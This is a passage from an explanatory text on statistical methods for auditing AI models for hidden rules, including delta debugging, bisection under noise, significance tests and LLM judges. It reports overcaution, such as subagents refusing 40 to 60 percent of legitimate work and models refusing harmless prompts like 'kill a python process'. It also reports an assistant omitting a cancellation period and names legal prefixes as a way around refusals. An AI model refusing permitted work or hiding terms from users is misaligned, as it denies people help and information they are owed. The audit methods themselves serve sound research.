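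Two years later, *Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China* (Knockel and Ruan, 2021) described a filter that breaks the assumption about added text. Knockel and Ruan tested China's most popular email service by writing to a nonexistent address, so no email reached anyone. The server replied "Mail content denied" if the text was forbidden and returned a mailbox error if it was not. They found 173 forbidden combinations and 43 "extenuating" combinations that switched off the censorship of particular forbidden ones. Many of the extenuating combinations were addresses of link-shortening services, and one was the name of the banned religious movement Falun Gong in traditional characters.

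The exceptions caused errors in the search. A test email could contain two forbidden combinations, one of them inactive because of an exception elsewhere in the text. When the search deleted the exception, the inactive rule took effect, and earlier results for the other rule no longer held. The final output still triggered a block but could include words that had nothing to do with it. Knockel and Ruan fixed this by rerunning the search on its own output until the output stopped changing.

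The largest of these studies, *Missing Links*, found over 60,000 rules on eight platforms, including the search engines Baidu and Microsoft Bing and the social network Weibo. Some platforms announced that they had censored a search, but others showed nothing, which is also what happens when no page matches. Citizen Lab told the two cases apart with "truisms", searches that must have results. On Bing it searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the suspect text. Pages containing "microsoft" exist, so an empty result meant that the suspect text had triggered censorship. On the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao it searched for posts containing "the" but not the suspect text, which worked because the filter reacted even to words that the search excluded.

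An assistant may fail to respond to a passage simply because it has nothing to say about it. To check for this, an auditor can put the passage after a question with a known answer, such as "What is 7 plus 5? Ignore the text below." If the assistant doesn't answer 12, but does when the auditor replaces the passage with harmless text of the same length, something in the passage is interfering.

Finding the exact keyword also prevents wrong explanations. In 2022 the journalist Wenhao Ma discovered that Weibo censored searches for "potato" after a public argument between Xi Jinping and Justin Trudeau, whose Chinese nickname means "little potato". The nickname was censored, but the English word triggered a rule against "pot", slang for marijuana.

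### When the response varies at random

QQMail blocked forbidden text consistently, so each step of a binary search needed only one email. An assistant's answers to the same input usually vary, and one misleading answer can make the search continue in the wrong half of the text.

Suppose one of 64 commits contains a trigger, and the odd response appears 90 percent of the time when the trigger is present and 5 percent of the time when it is absent. Finding the commit takes six halvings. If the tester sends one message per halving and the trigger is in the tested half every time, the chance of choosing the wrong half at least once is $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47 percent.

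The tester can repeat each test and go with the majority. With three repeats, a step goes wrong if the odd response fails to appear at least twice:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Over six steps, the risk adds up to at most 17 percent. With five repeats, the risk is about 0.9 percent per step and 5 percent overall, and the search takes 30 messages.

At the end, a tester can also check the answer by sending the final commit alone ten times. The odd response should appear about nine times if that commit is the real trigger, and probably once or not at all if the search picked the wrong one.

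A real rule can change the model's behaviour in far fewer than 90 percent of runs. Arthur describes a reminder that Claude Code added every time it read a file, telling the model to consider whether the file was malware and to refuse to improve the code. Subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of a larger task, took this as a ban on editing any file and refused between 40 and 60 percent of legitimate work. One run without the reminder and without a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the reminder caused the refusals, since about half the runs with it have no refusal either.

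The number of repeats needed rises steeply as the effect gets weaker. The phone company's assistant, for example, omitted the free cancellation period in 70 percent of replies with the trigger and 20 percent without it. To find which of 64 messages in a chat causes the omission, with the same 5 percent overall risk of error, a tester needs about 21 repeats at each of six steps, or 126 in all. A step counts as positive if at least 10 of its 21 replies omit the period. If the rates were 30 and 20 percent, each step would need about 420 repeats and the whole search about 2,500.

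Probabilistic bisection gets more information from each reply because it never rules out a candidate completely. The tester gives each of the 64 commits a probability of 1/64, sends half of them and updates the probabilities after the reply. With rates of 90 and 5 percent, an odd response makes each commit in the tested half 18 times as likely relative to those in the other half. The next message contains commits whose probabilities add up to about one half. If a reply was misleading, later replies gradually shift the probability back, whereas ordinary bisection never returns to a half it has discarded. Each reply gives about 0.62 bits of information, and picking one commit out of 64 takes six bits, so an ideal search would need about ten messages on average instead of 30.

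Noise affects ddmin more than bisection, because ddmin runs more tests and never restores text it has deleted. If the odd response appears by chance after the trigger has been deleted, ddmin loses the trigger permanently. Missing the odd response while the trigger is still present only leaves some unnecessary text in the result. A tester should therefore repeat a test several times before accepting a deletion, but can reject one after fewer repeats.

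### Shrinking prompts that a model refuses

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) applies delta debugging to overrefusal, in which a language model turns down a harmless request because it looks dangerous. The program starts from a refused prompt and removes sentences until only one is left, then removes words. A small model called Qwen3Guard classifies each reply as a refusal or not. On 400 replies that three people also labelled, its label differed from the majority's six times, and each time it had labelled an ordinary reply as a refusal.

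In one example, a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" DDOR reduces the question to the word "kill", and the model answers when that word is changed to "terminate".

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. It needed 10.57 calls per prompt on XSTest, a hand-written set of harmless prompts with alarming words, and 17.66 on a harder set called OR-Bench. These numbers are low mainly because the prompts are short, averaging about 8 and 18 words. Dropping one word at a time and keeping each deletion that leaves the refusal in place would have taken about as many calls. Delta debugging saves many more calls on inputs of hundreds or thousands of words.

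To check the fragments, Zhou and colleagues had another model reword only the fragment in each refused prompt. On average, the six models then answered 86 percent of the XSTest prompts and 52 percent of the OR-Bench prompts. Rewriting the whole prompt worked for 64 percent on OR-Bench, so the rest of the wording also mattered in some prompts. Aider, a coding assistant running on GPT-5 mini, refused 191 of 482 harmless programming requests, and rewording the fragments fixed 121 of those refusals.

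A second check put the fragments into new, harmless prompts. Qwen3-30B refused about 30 percent of the prompts built around one fragment and 38 percent of those built around two. An exact-match rule would have blocked nearly all of them. The fragments are therefore better understood as making a refusal more likely, though the surrounding text can outweigh them.

Deleting words may also have changed the meaning of some prompts. One fragment that DDOR extracted for GPT-5 is "some questionable methods taxes?", and the deleted words may have made the original request innocent. A model could refuse the fragment for a good reason and the full prompt for a bad one. Zeller met the same problem with crashes. Zhou and colleagues accept this and call each fragment a minimal sufficient trigger, not the only cause.

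DDOR handles randomness less thoroughly. It sends each shortened prompt once, at temperature 0, and Zhou and colleagues average their results over five runs. Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers, as the 80 different replies about Richard Feynman showed. Averaging steadies the overall percentages but can't show whether a given fragment is right. An auditor who wants to report one fragment as the trigger would have to resend it many times, along with versions that each leave out one word.

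## Testing for a change when the answers vary at random

An auditor who sends each of two versions of an input many times gets two sets of answers. The sets will differ a little even if the assistant has no hidden rule, so the auditor needs to know how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

### One answer to each version

Suppose an assistant refuses a certain request 20 percent of the time, whichever name the request contains. Someone who sends it once with each of two names will get an answer to the first and a refusal to the second 16 percent of the time. If a hidden rule raised the refusal rate for the second name to 60 percent, this would happen 48 percent of the time, which is only three times as often.

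Comparing the wording of two answers is even less useful, because long answers nearly always differ. In the Thinking Machines experiment with the Feynman prompt, two runs picked at random would match at most 8 percent of the time, even at temperature 0. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore compares whole sets of answers. In a plain-language summary by Rauba and colleagues, someone asks for a treatment recommendation, changes the patient's gender and gets a different recommendation. Asking once each way cannot show whether the change of gender caused the difference.

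Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a single reply misleads. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each at a range of temperatures, and a judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of the 20 in 92.5 percent of cases. Requests about copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Of these, 89 percent fell below Larsen's threshold for a stable response, while none of the requests about self-harm did. Single replies are therefore least reliable on borderline requests, where an auditor is most likely to suspect a special rule.

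### The null hypothesis

The auditor starts by assuming that the change to the input makes no difference. For an original input $x$ and a changed input $x'$, this null hypothesis is

$$H_0: P(\cdot \mid x) = P(\cdot \mid x')$$

The auditor then collects answers to both versions and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, so when there is no real difference, at most about one test in twenty gives a false alarm.

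A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that there is a 98 percent chance of a hidden rule, that the difference is large, or that anyone intended it. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) expands the null hypothesis to include harmless rewordings, since these can also change the answers.

### Counting refusals

Refusals are the easiest outcome to test because each answer is either a refusal or not. Suppose the ferry company's assistant refuses 1 of 20 copies of a complaint signed by "a customer" and 8 of 20 copies signed by "a lawyer". Fisher's exact test gives a p-value for the difference.

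The 40 answers include 9 refusals. If the signature made no difference, the refusals would be spread over the answers like 9 marked cards in a shuffled deck of 40, dealt into two piles of 20. The probability that the first pile contains exactly $k$ of them is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{9-k}}{\binom{40}{9}}$$

This gives 0.0092 for one refusal and 0.0006 for none, or 0.0098 in total. An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, about 0.02.

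The test is exact because it counts the possible arrangements instead of approximating. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used it to compare how often four models stayed cautious about cause and effect in academic and practical settings. The samples were small, and some expected counts were below 5, where the usual approximations become unreliable.

Fisher's test also assumes that the answers are independent. If the auditor sends 100 different complaints once each with both signatures, the two answers to each complaint are not independent, because some complaints tend to be refused whoever signs them. McNemar's test allows for this by using only the complaints whose outcome changed with the signature. If the signature made no difference, a change from answer to refusal would be as likely as the reverse. Suppose 12 complaints switched to a refusal and 3 switched to an answer.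 Fifteen fair coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 3.5 percent of the time, so $p = 0.035$.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) used McNemar's test to study prefixes that invoke legal authority, which people also use to get around refusals. The researchers gave small models harmless prompts from OR-Bench and real paragraphs from Swiss federal court decisions, with and without a prefix. The prefixes significantly increased refusals in Llama, Apertus and Gemma in all three languages tested. Each comparison used one answer per version of each prompt, so the evidence came from the number of different prompts.

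Repeating a few prompts many times can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. The odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's own API as for the rest. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio was 15 to 30 when they treated answers to the same prompt as related, but 6 to 78 when they treated answers from the same model as related. Only four of the models were Anthropic's, so their 2,820 answers are much weaker evidence about the provider than 2,820 independent observations would be.

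An auditor who sends one complaint 50 times with each signature has the same problem. The result may be reliable for that complaint, but it is weak evidence of how the assistant treats lawyers in general. To test that, the auditor needs many different complaints and should treat each one as a single unit in the analysis.

### How many answers to collect

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the refusal rates for the two versions and $\bar p$ their average. The number of answers per version is approximately

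$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms and $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real difference, so the power of the test is $1-\beta$. The $z$ values, which come from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 0.84 for 80 percent power.

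An auditor needs 49 answers per version to tell a refusal rate of 5 percent from one of 25 percent. The numerator of the formula is $(1.96 \times 0.505 + 0.84 \times 0.485)^2 = 1.95$, and dividing by $0.2^2$ gives 48.8. Fisher's test is somewhat stricter than the approximation behind this formula, so an auditor who plans to use that test should collect about 59 answers per version.

Twenty answers per version would be too few to reliably distinguish refusal rates of 5 and 25 percent. A typical result would be 1 refusal against 5, with a p-value of 0.18. Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 30 percent of the time, so an auditor who took a non-significant result to mean no change would miss a real one in about seven audits out of ten.

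Small differences take far more answers to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Fifteen answers per version would be enough to detect the phone company's missing cancellation period if it were left out of 70 percent of replies with one version and 20 percent with the other. If the rates were 30 and 20 percent, the auditor would need 294 answers per version.

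Before starting, the auditor should decide how many answers to collect. Testing after every few answers and stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 makes a false alarm more likely, because each test is another opportunity for one.

### Comparing whole texts

A hidden rule may change what an assistant says without making it refuse. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect then has nothing obvious to count. Rauba and colleagues developed a four-step method for this situation, called distribution-based perturbation analysis.

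1. Collect $k$ answers to the original input and $k$ to the changed one.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding and measure how similar the answers are to each other. An embedding is a list of numbers from a separate model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. One group of similarities, $P_0$, compares the original answers with each other. The other, $P_1$, compares each original answer with each new one. With 20 answers per version, $P_0$ contains 190 similarities and $P_1$ contains 400.
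3. Measure how far apart $P_0$ and $P_1$ are. If the change has no effect, new answers should resemble the original ones about as much as the original ones resemble each other.
4. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance would produce a gap that large.

For the third step, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_0 \,\|\, P_1) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_0 + P_1)$$

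The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches a fixed maximum when they don't overlap at all.

The permutation test pools all $2k$ answers, deals them at random into two new groups of $k$ and recalculates the divergence. It does this $B$ times. If the change to the input has no effect, the real grouping is just another random deal, and its divergence should not stand out. The p-value is

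$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random deals with a divergence at least as large as the real one}}{1 + B}$$

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real grouping as one of the deals, so the p-value can never be zero. With 999 deals, the smallest possible value is 0.001. Reshuffling doesn't require more answers from the assistant, which are the main cost.

The test has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because each answer appears in many similarities and one strange answer can shift dozens of them at once. The paper's earlier version, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), treated the similarities as interchangeable. The published version corrects this.

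### Asking a model to act as a doctor or a child

In their main case study, Rauba and colleagues asked several models a medical question, then asked it again after an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers much the same and four other roles to change them.

With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles made a significant difference, so the test raised no false alarms on them. It detected five of the eight changes that Rauba and colleagues expected from the other four roles. With GPT-4, the comedian (divergence 0.32) and a reviewer for NeurIPS, an AI conference (0.28), made a significant difference, but the child (0.27) and the robot from the future (0.15) did not. With GPT-3.5, the child, the reviewer and the robot made a significant difference, but the comedian did not. With a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, the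 doctor, nurse and medical practitioner made a significant difference, and none of the four other roles did.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of embedding model. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the study with four of them, they got the following divergences:

| Embedding model | "Act as a doctor" | "Act as a child" |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.33 (p < 0.01) |
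| Jasper | 0.07 (p < 0.001) | 0.48 (p < 0.001) |
| Stella | 0.07 (p < 0.001) | 0.41 (p < 0.001) |
| Kalm | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.35 (p < 0.001) |

With Ada, the doctor role has no detectable effect, while all eight roles have a significant effect with the other three. The choice of distance measure matters in a similar way, since three versions of energy distance also flagged every role, including the medical ones. Rauba and colleagues' own figures don't support their description of the significance decisions as consistent across measures.

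The relative size of the effects is more consistent across embedding models than the significance verdict. With every embedding model, the child prompt changes the answers more than the doctor prompt does, and with three of them its divergence is more than five times as large. Telling a model to act as a doctor probably does change its answers slightly, and a sensitive enough test will detect that, so an auditor should report the size of a difference along with its p-value. Divergences from different embedding models are not comparable, though. For the doctor prompt, Ada's divergence of 0.21 was not significant, but Kalm's 0.03 was.

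### Changes that the text test misses

Rauba and colleagues point out that their test can detect only differences that show up in the similarity scores. If the phone company's assistant leaves one sentence about the cancellation period out of a 300-word reply, the embedding may hardly change. An auditor who suspects this omission should count the replies that mention the period and compare the counts with Fisher's test. The similarity test is more useful for finding changes that nobody has thought to count.

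The divergence between $P_0$ and $P_1$ can also miss a change even with a better embedding, because neither group includes similarities among the new answers. Suppose a bank's assistant recommends savings accounts in half of its answers and bonds in the other half, but a hidden rule makes it recommend bonds every time a customer mentions retirement. Two original answers agree half the time, and so do an original answer and a new one. If the savings answers resemble each other as closely as the bond answers do, $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the same, and the test will miss the rule however many answers the auditor collects. Counting bond recommendations would reveal it easily, since 10 in 20 against 20 in 20 gives a p-value of about 0.0004.

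Energy distance avoids this problem. It doubles the average distance between the two groups and subtracts the average distance within each group, so it accounts for the new answers becoming more alike.

A second case study suggests that the text test can be weak in practice. Rauba and colleagues described patients to several models and asked for advice on heart disease under the guidelines of NICE, which advises the health service in England. The advice should change with important details, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group, but not with irrelevant ones, such as the patient's name. According to their conference poster, when the test flagged 5 percent of irrelevant changes, it detected 23 percent of important changes for Mistral-7B, the best result among eight models. For GPT-3.5 it detected 4 percent, which is no better than guessing.

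Rauba and colleagues treat these figures as a measure of the models, since a good model should change its advice when the patient's condition changes. But a test too weak to detect such changes would produce the same figures. Nearly all the sample answers in the paper recommend giving up smoking, eating better and exercising more, so a change in the advice on medication might affect only a sentence or two.

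Long inputs make detection harder still. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the role study with prompts of 100 to 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect at 800 or 900. An auditor who finds nothing with a long prompt should try a shorter one before concluding that the change has no effect.

### Testing many changes at once

An auditor who tests 60 names at a threshold of 0.05 should expect about three false alarms if the assistant has no rule about any of them, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates for the general case. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or 95 percent.

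*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), a follow-up by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, replaces each token in a prompt with similar ones and highlights the tokens that affect the answers most. In one example, the answers to a request for legal advice depended on the person's name. This is useful for finding a suspicious word, but it requires at least one comparison per token, so a prompt of 200 tokens needs at least 200.

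The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests $m$. With 60 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects slightly more real changes. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large.

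The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

and reports that one and all the smaller ones. Suppose the six smallest p-values from 20 tests are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor would report six findings. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five, while Bonferroni and Holm each keep only the first.

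*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) provides a larger example. It compared the acceptance rates of 146 topics at a machine-learning conference with the overall rate. Without correction, 59 differences were significant. Benjamini-Hochberg kept 49 and Holm kept 19. The Benjamini-Yekutieli method, a stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg that works however the tests depend on each other, kept 31. The study needed this method because the topics overlapped. Audits often have a similar problem because they compare every changed input with the same set of original answers. If that set happens to contain unusually few refusals, all the changed inputs will seem to increase refusals.

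Stricter thresholds require more answers. The table gives the number per version for 80 percent power with a Bonferroni correction:

| Refusal rates | 1 test | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 70% | 15 | 36 | 46 |
| 5% and 25% | 49 | 118 | 151 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 | 699 | 898 |

For rates of 5 and 25 percent, going from one test to 1,000 only triples the answers needed per version, but the whole audit still needs about 151,000 messages. An auditor can avoid most of these messages by testing in two stages, as Keller did with misspellings on the iPhone. The first stage uses few answers and a loose threshold, or Benjamini-Hochberg, to choose candidates. The second stage tests those candidates with new answers and corrects only for the number of candidates. Reusing the first-stage answers would bring back the false alarms, because some candidates passed the first stage only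 by luck.

A permutation test with 999 random deals can't give a p-value below 0.001, so no result could pass a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, where the threshold is 0.0005. The auditor would need at least 1,999 deals, which would take only more computing time.

### Temperature zero and caching

Auditors still need statistics when they set the temperature to 0. Larsen sent each request five times at temperature 0 and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73 percent of the requests. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18 percent. Between 5 and 12 percent of the requests got different labels across the five replies, depending on the model.

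*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task three times on GPT-5, where the setting is unavailable. The overall success rate stayed close to 96 percent, but the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the 43 items. Auditors often care about individual cases, and those results can change even when the average is steady.

Testing at temperature 0 is also misleading if the assistant normally runs at a higher temperature. An assistant that refuses a request 40 percent of the time in ordinary use may never refuse it at temperature 0, because the first word of an answer is more likely than the first word of a refusal. Auditors should use the same settings as ordinary users where they can.

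Caching can also affect the results. To save time, a server may store its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again. Thinking Machines explains that this can cause rounding differences too, so later requests may get slightly different results from the first. A service may also store whole answers and return the same text to anyone who repeats a question. In that case, 20 answers are one answer copied 20 times, and Fisher's test will give a p-value far too small.

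If long replies match word for word at a normal temperature, the system may be reusing stored answers. To get new ones, the auditor can add a harmless detail that changes each time, such as a reference number, to both versions. Each message should also start a new chat with the memory feature off, so that earlier questions don't influence later ones. It is better to send the two versions in random order than to send all of one and then all of the other, so that if the company updates the system halfway through, the update affects both about equally.

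### A language model as the judge

Someone has to decide whether each reply is a refusal, and in large audits another language model usually does it. The judge makes mistakes. Let $q_1$ be the share of real refusals that it labels correctly and $q_0$ the share of other replies that it labels correctly. If the true refusal rate is $\theta$, the judge will report on average

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

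Suppose the judge is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of reply. True rates of 5 and 25 percent then become reported rates of 14 and 30 percent. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 16, and the number of answers needed per version rises from 49 to 105.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the estimate by reversing the formula:

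$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the reported rate of 30 percent, this gives (0.30 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 25 percent. The auditor can estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample of replies that people have also labelled, but the uncertainty in those estimates widens the confidence interval for $\theta$. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with $q_0$ at 0.7 and $q_1$ at 0.9, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points required about 200 human labels, even when the judge labelled unlimited replies.

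*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to show that a failure rate is below some limit, for instance that an assistant refuses fewer than 5 percent of harmless requests. It converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report, then makes it stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge's errors. This keeps the risk of wrongly concluding that the failure rate is below the limit at the chosen level.

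If the judge makes the same errors on both versions, a rule is harder to find, but the errors do not create false alarms. Errors that depend on the version are more dangerous because they can create false alarms. Suppose the assistant refuses 5 percent of complaints regardless of who signs them. The judge mistakes 2 percent of ordinary replies to customers for refusals, but 20 percent of those to lawyers, because those replies use more cautious language. It will report refusal rates of about 6 and 24 percent. With 100 answers per version, that difference will usually look highly significant, although the assistant treats everyone the same. Lee and colleagues mention that a reply's length and style can influence a judge. Removing the signature and the original message before the judge sees the reply helps, but the reply may still reveal which version it answers.

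Judges are fairly accurate at recognising refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the judge's labels matched human decisions on 95 of 100 replies. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), two people checked 200 of a judge's decisions on whether a model had helped, deflected or refused. Their agreement with the judge was 0.89 and 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On whether the reply engaged with the user's reasons, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.59, because the judge labelled replies as engaging too often. An auditor should therefore trust a judge less when looking for a subtle change in tone or helpfulness than when counting refusals.

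The judge's answers can vary too. Larsen found 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 7B had given five identical replies at temperature 0. For 9 of these requests, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to the identical replies. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, and setting it to 0 would probably have reduced this variation. For nearly all their models, Weidener and colleagues took the majority label from three judges, none made by the company whose model was being judged. Using the majority label reduces random errors but not mistakes that all three judges share.

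For a small audit, the simplest solution is for people to label the replies. Distinguishing a rate of 5 percent from a rate of 25 percent takes about 100 replies in total. Two people can read that many in an afternoon, without knowing which version each reply came from.

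## Telling a special case from ordinary sensitivity to wording

Small changes to a question, even to its punctuation, usually shift a language model's response distribution a little. An equality test becomes more sensitive as the auditor collects more answers, so with enough of them it will detect a significant difference between two messages that any reader would call the same. An auditor looking for a hidden rule therefore has to find out whether the suspect change shifts the answers more than harmless changes do.

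### Two dots in a name

For *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great, calling him "RA Fisher" in one version of the question and "R.A. Fisher" in the other. Over 168,700 yes-or-no answers to each version, the share of "Yes" was 0.870 for the first and 0.948 for the second, and the p-value was practically zero. Far fewer answers would be enough to mislead an auditor, since by the formula in the previous section, about 212 per version reveal a gap of that size four times out of five.

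The dots may not explain the whole gap. In the paper's main text both questions end "Was he great?", but the caption of the figure with the numbers ends the second with "Was he a great man?" If the caption is right, the ending changed too, and "a great man" sounds more like a question about Fisher's character. In a second experiment, Acharyya and colleagues asked another small model, Gemma 2 2B, to describe why Fisher was a great statistician, and changed only the dots. An equality test on the answers' text still reported differences undesirably often.

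The effect of harmless rewording on a model's answers depends on the model, the task and how much of the text changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, reworded descriptions of patients and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. The model's answer flipped in 6 percent of cases when the rewording changed 5 percent of the tokens, and in 14 percent when it changed 60 percent. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) tested a Gemini model by having it label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not, then rewording its instructions in three ways. Between 84.3 and 88.7 percent of the labels stayed the same. Ordinary randomness probably explains some of the changed labels.

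Larger models tend to be less sensitive to rewording. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites a study of survey questions about values in which this was generally true, although rewording still affected every model. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that rewording 262 dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object caused no reliable shift in any of four models. But that result is an average over all the dilemmas, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, so it is weak evidence that the answer to any single question is stable.

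### The test against a set of harmless rewordings

Acharyya and colleagues change the null hypothesis. Instead of assuming that the suspect input gets the same answers as the original, they assume that it gets answers within the range that harmless rewordings produce. The test works as follows:

1. Choose $m$ rewordings of the original question that should not matter.
2. Send each one $r$ times and record the share of "Yes" answers, $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_m$.
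3. Send the suspect input $r$ times and record its share, $\hat p'$.
4. Find the smallest gap between the suspect and any of the rewordings:

$$T = \min_{j} |\hat p_j - \hat p'|$$

5. Report a difference only if $T$ is larger than a tolerance $\epsilon$.

A suspect input therefore passes if even one harmless rewording gets a similar rate of "Yes".

The number of rewordings matters because a small set may leave parts of the harmless range uncovered. Suppose harmless rates are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.05. A new harmless wording with a rate of 0.4, at the very edge, has a one-in-four chance of lying within the tolerance of any given rewording. All $m$ rewordings miss it with probability $0.75^m$, which falls below 5 percent at 11 rewordings. With a tolerance of 0.02, it takes 29. In general, for harmless rates between $a$ and $b$ and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$,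 the auditor needs

$$m \ge \frac{\log \alpha}{\log\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{b-a}\right)}$$

This assumes that the auditor knows every rate exactly. When the rates are estimates from $r$ answers each, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon - \sqrt{\log r / r}}{b-a}\right)^m + \frac{2m}{\sqrt r}$$

With a fixed budget of messages, testing more rewordings leaves fewer answers for each, so the estimates become noisier. With many noisy estimates, one is more likely to land near the suspect's rate by chance and hide a real rule. Acharyya and colleagues show that the number of answers per rewording has to grow faster than the square of the number of rewordings. If it does, and the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the test eventually detects any rate outside the harmless range.

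With 11 rewordings, the guarantee against false alarms requires about 194,000 answers per rewording just to bring the last term of the bound down to 5 percent. The paper's simulations show that the bound is often loose, so the test may work well with fewer. Anyone who wants the guarantee should use the theorem's formula, because the printed algorithm has $2m/r$ where the theorem has $2m/\sqrt r$. In one of the paper's runs, with 26 rewordings and 192,307 answers each, the theorem's bound on the false-alarm rate is about 12 percent, above the 10 percent target.

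The mathematics also assumes that harmless rates are spread evenly across their range and that the suspect's rate is independent of them. The estimate of average power also assumes that the suspect's rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The harmless rates in the paper's own example were visibly uneven, so the first assumption failed there. If most rewordings have rates near the middle of the range and a few have rates at the edge, a sample of 11 will probably miss those few, and a harmless wording with a rate at the edge will then set off a false alarm.

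For the Fisher question, the harmless set had 72 wordings, which added "Prof." or "Professor", spelled out his first name, replaced "was a" with "worked as a" or called him a biostatistician. The test rarely reported a difference for "R.A. Fisher". It readily reported one when the question called him a eugenicist, and also for "geneticist" when the budget was large enough. The experiment used about 24 million answers, which took roughly 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200.

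The analysis covers only yes-or-no answers, and Acharyya and colleagues expect free text to need a radically different approach unless a standard family of distributions fits it. Auditors can still use the test for many hidden rules by asking yes-or-no questions about a free-text reply, such as "Did the assistant refuse?" or "Did the reply mention the cancellation period?"

### Placebo perturbations

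Few auditors can send a commercial assistant millions of messages, but the same idea works on a smaller scale. The auditor tests the suspect change alongside several placebo perturbations, which are changes of the same kind that should make no difference. The suspect change is worth investigating only if its effect stands out from those of the placebos.

Yang and colleagues show that ordinary sensitivity to wording can look like gender bias. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of cases. Rewording one sentence without changing the gender altered the answer in 14.1 percent of cases, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

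They then repeated part of an earlier study in which gender and writing style had seemed to affect medical advice. Two Llama models answered three questions about 100 patients, with the text changed in four ways. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model, question and change, the change moved the answers more than repeated sampling of the same prompt did, which is roughly what an equality test detects. In 12 of those 14, it moved them no more than a harmless rewording of the same size did.

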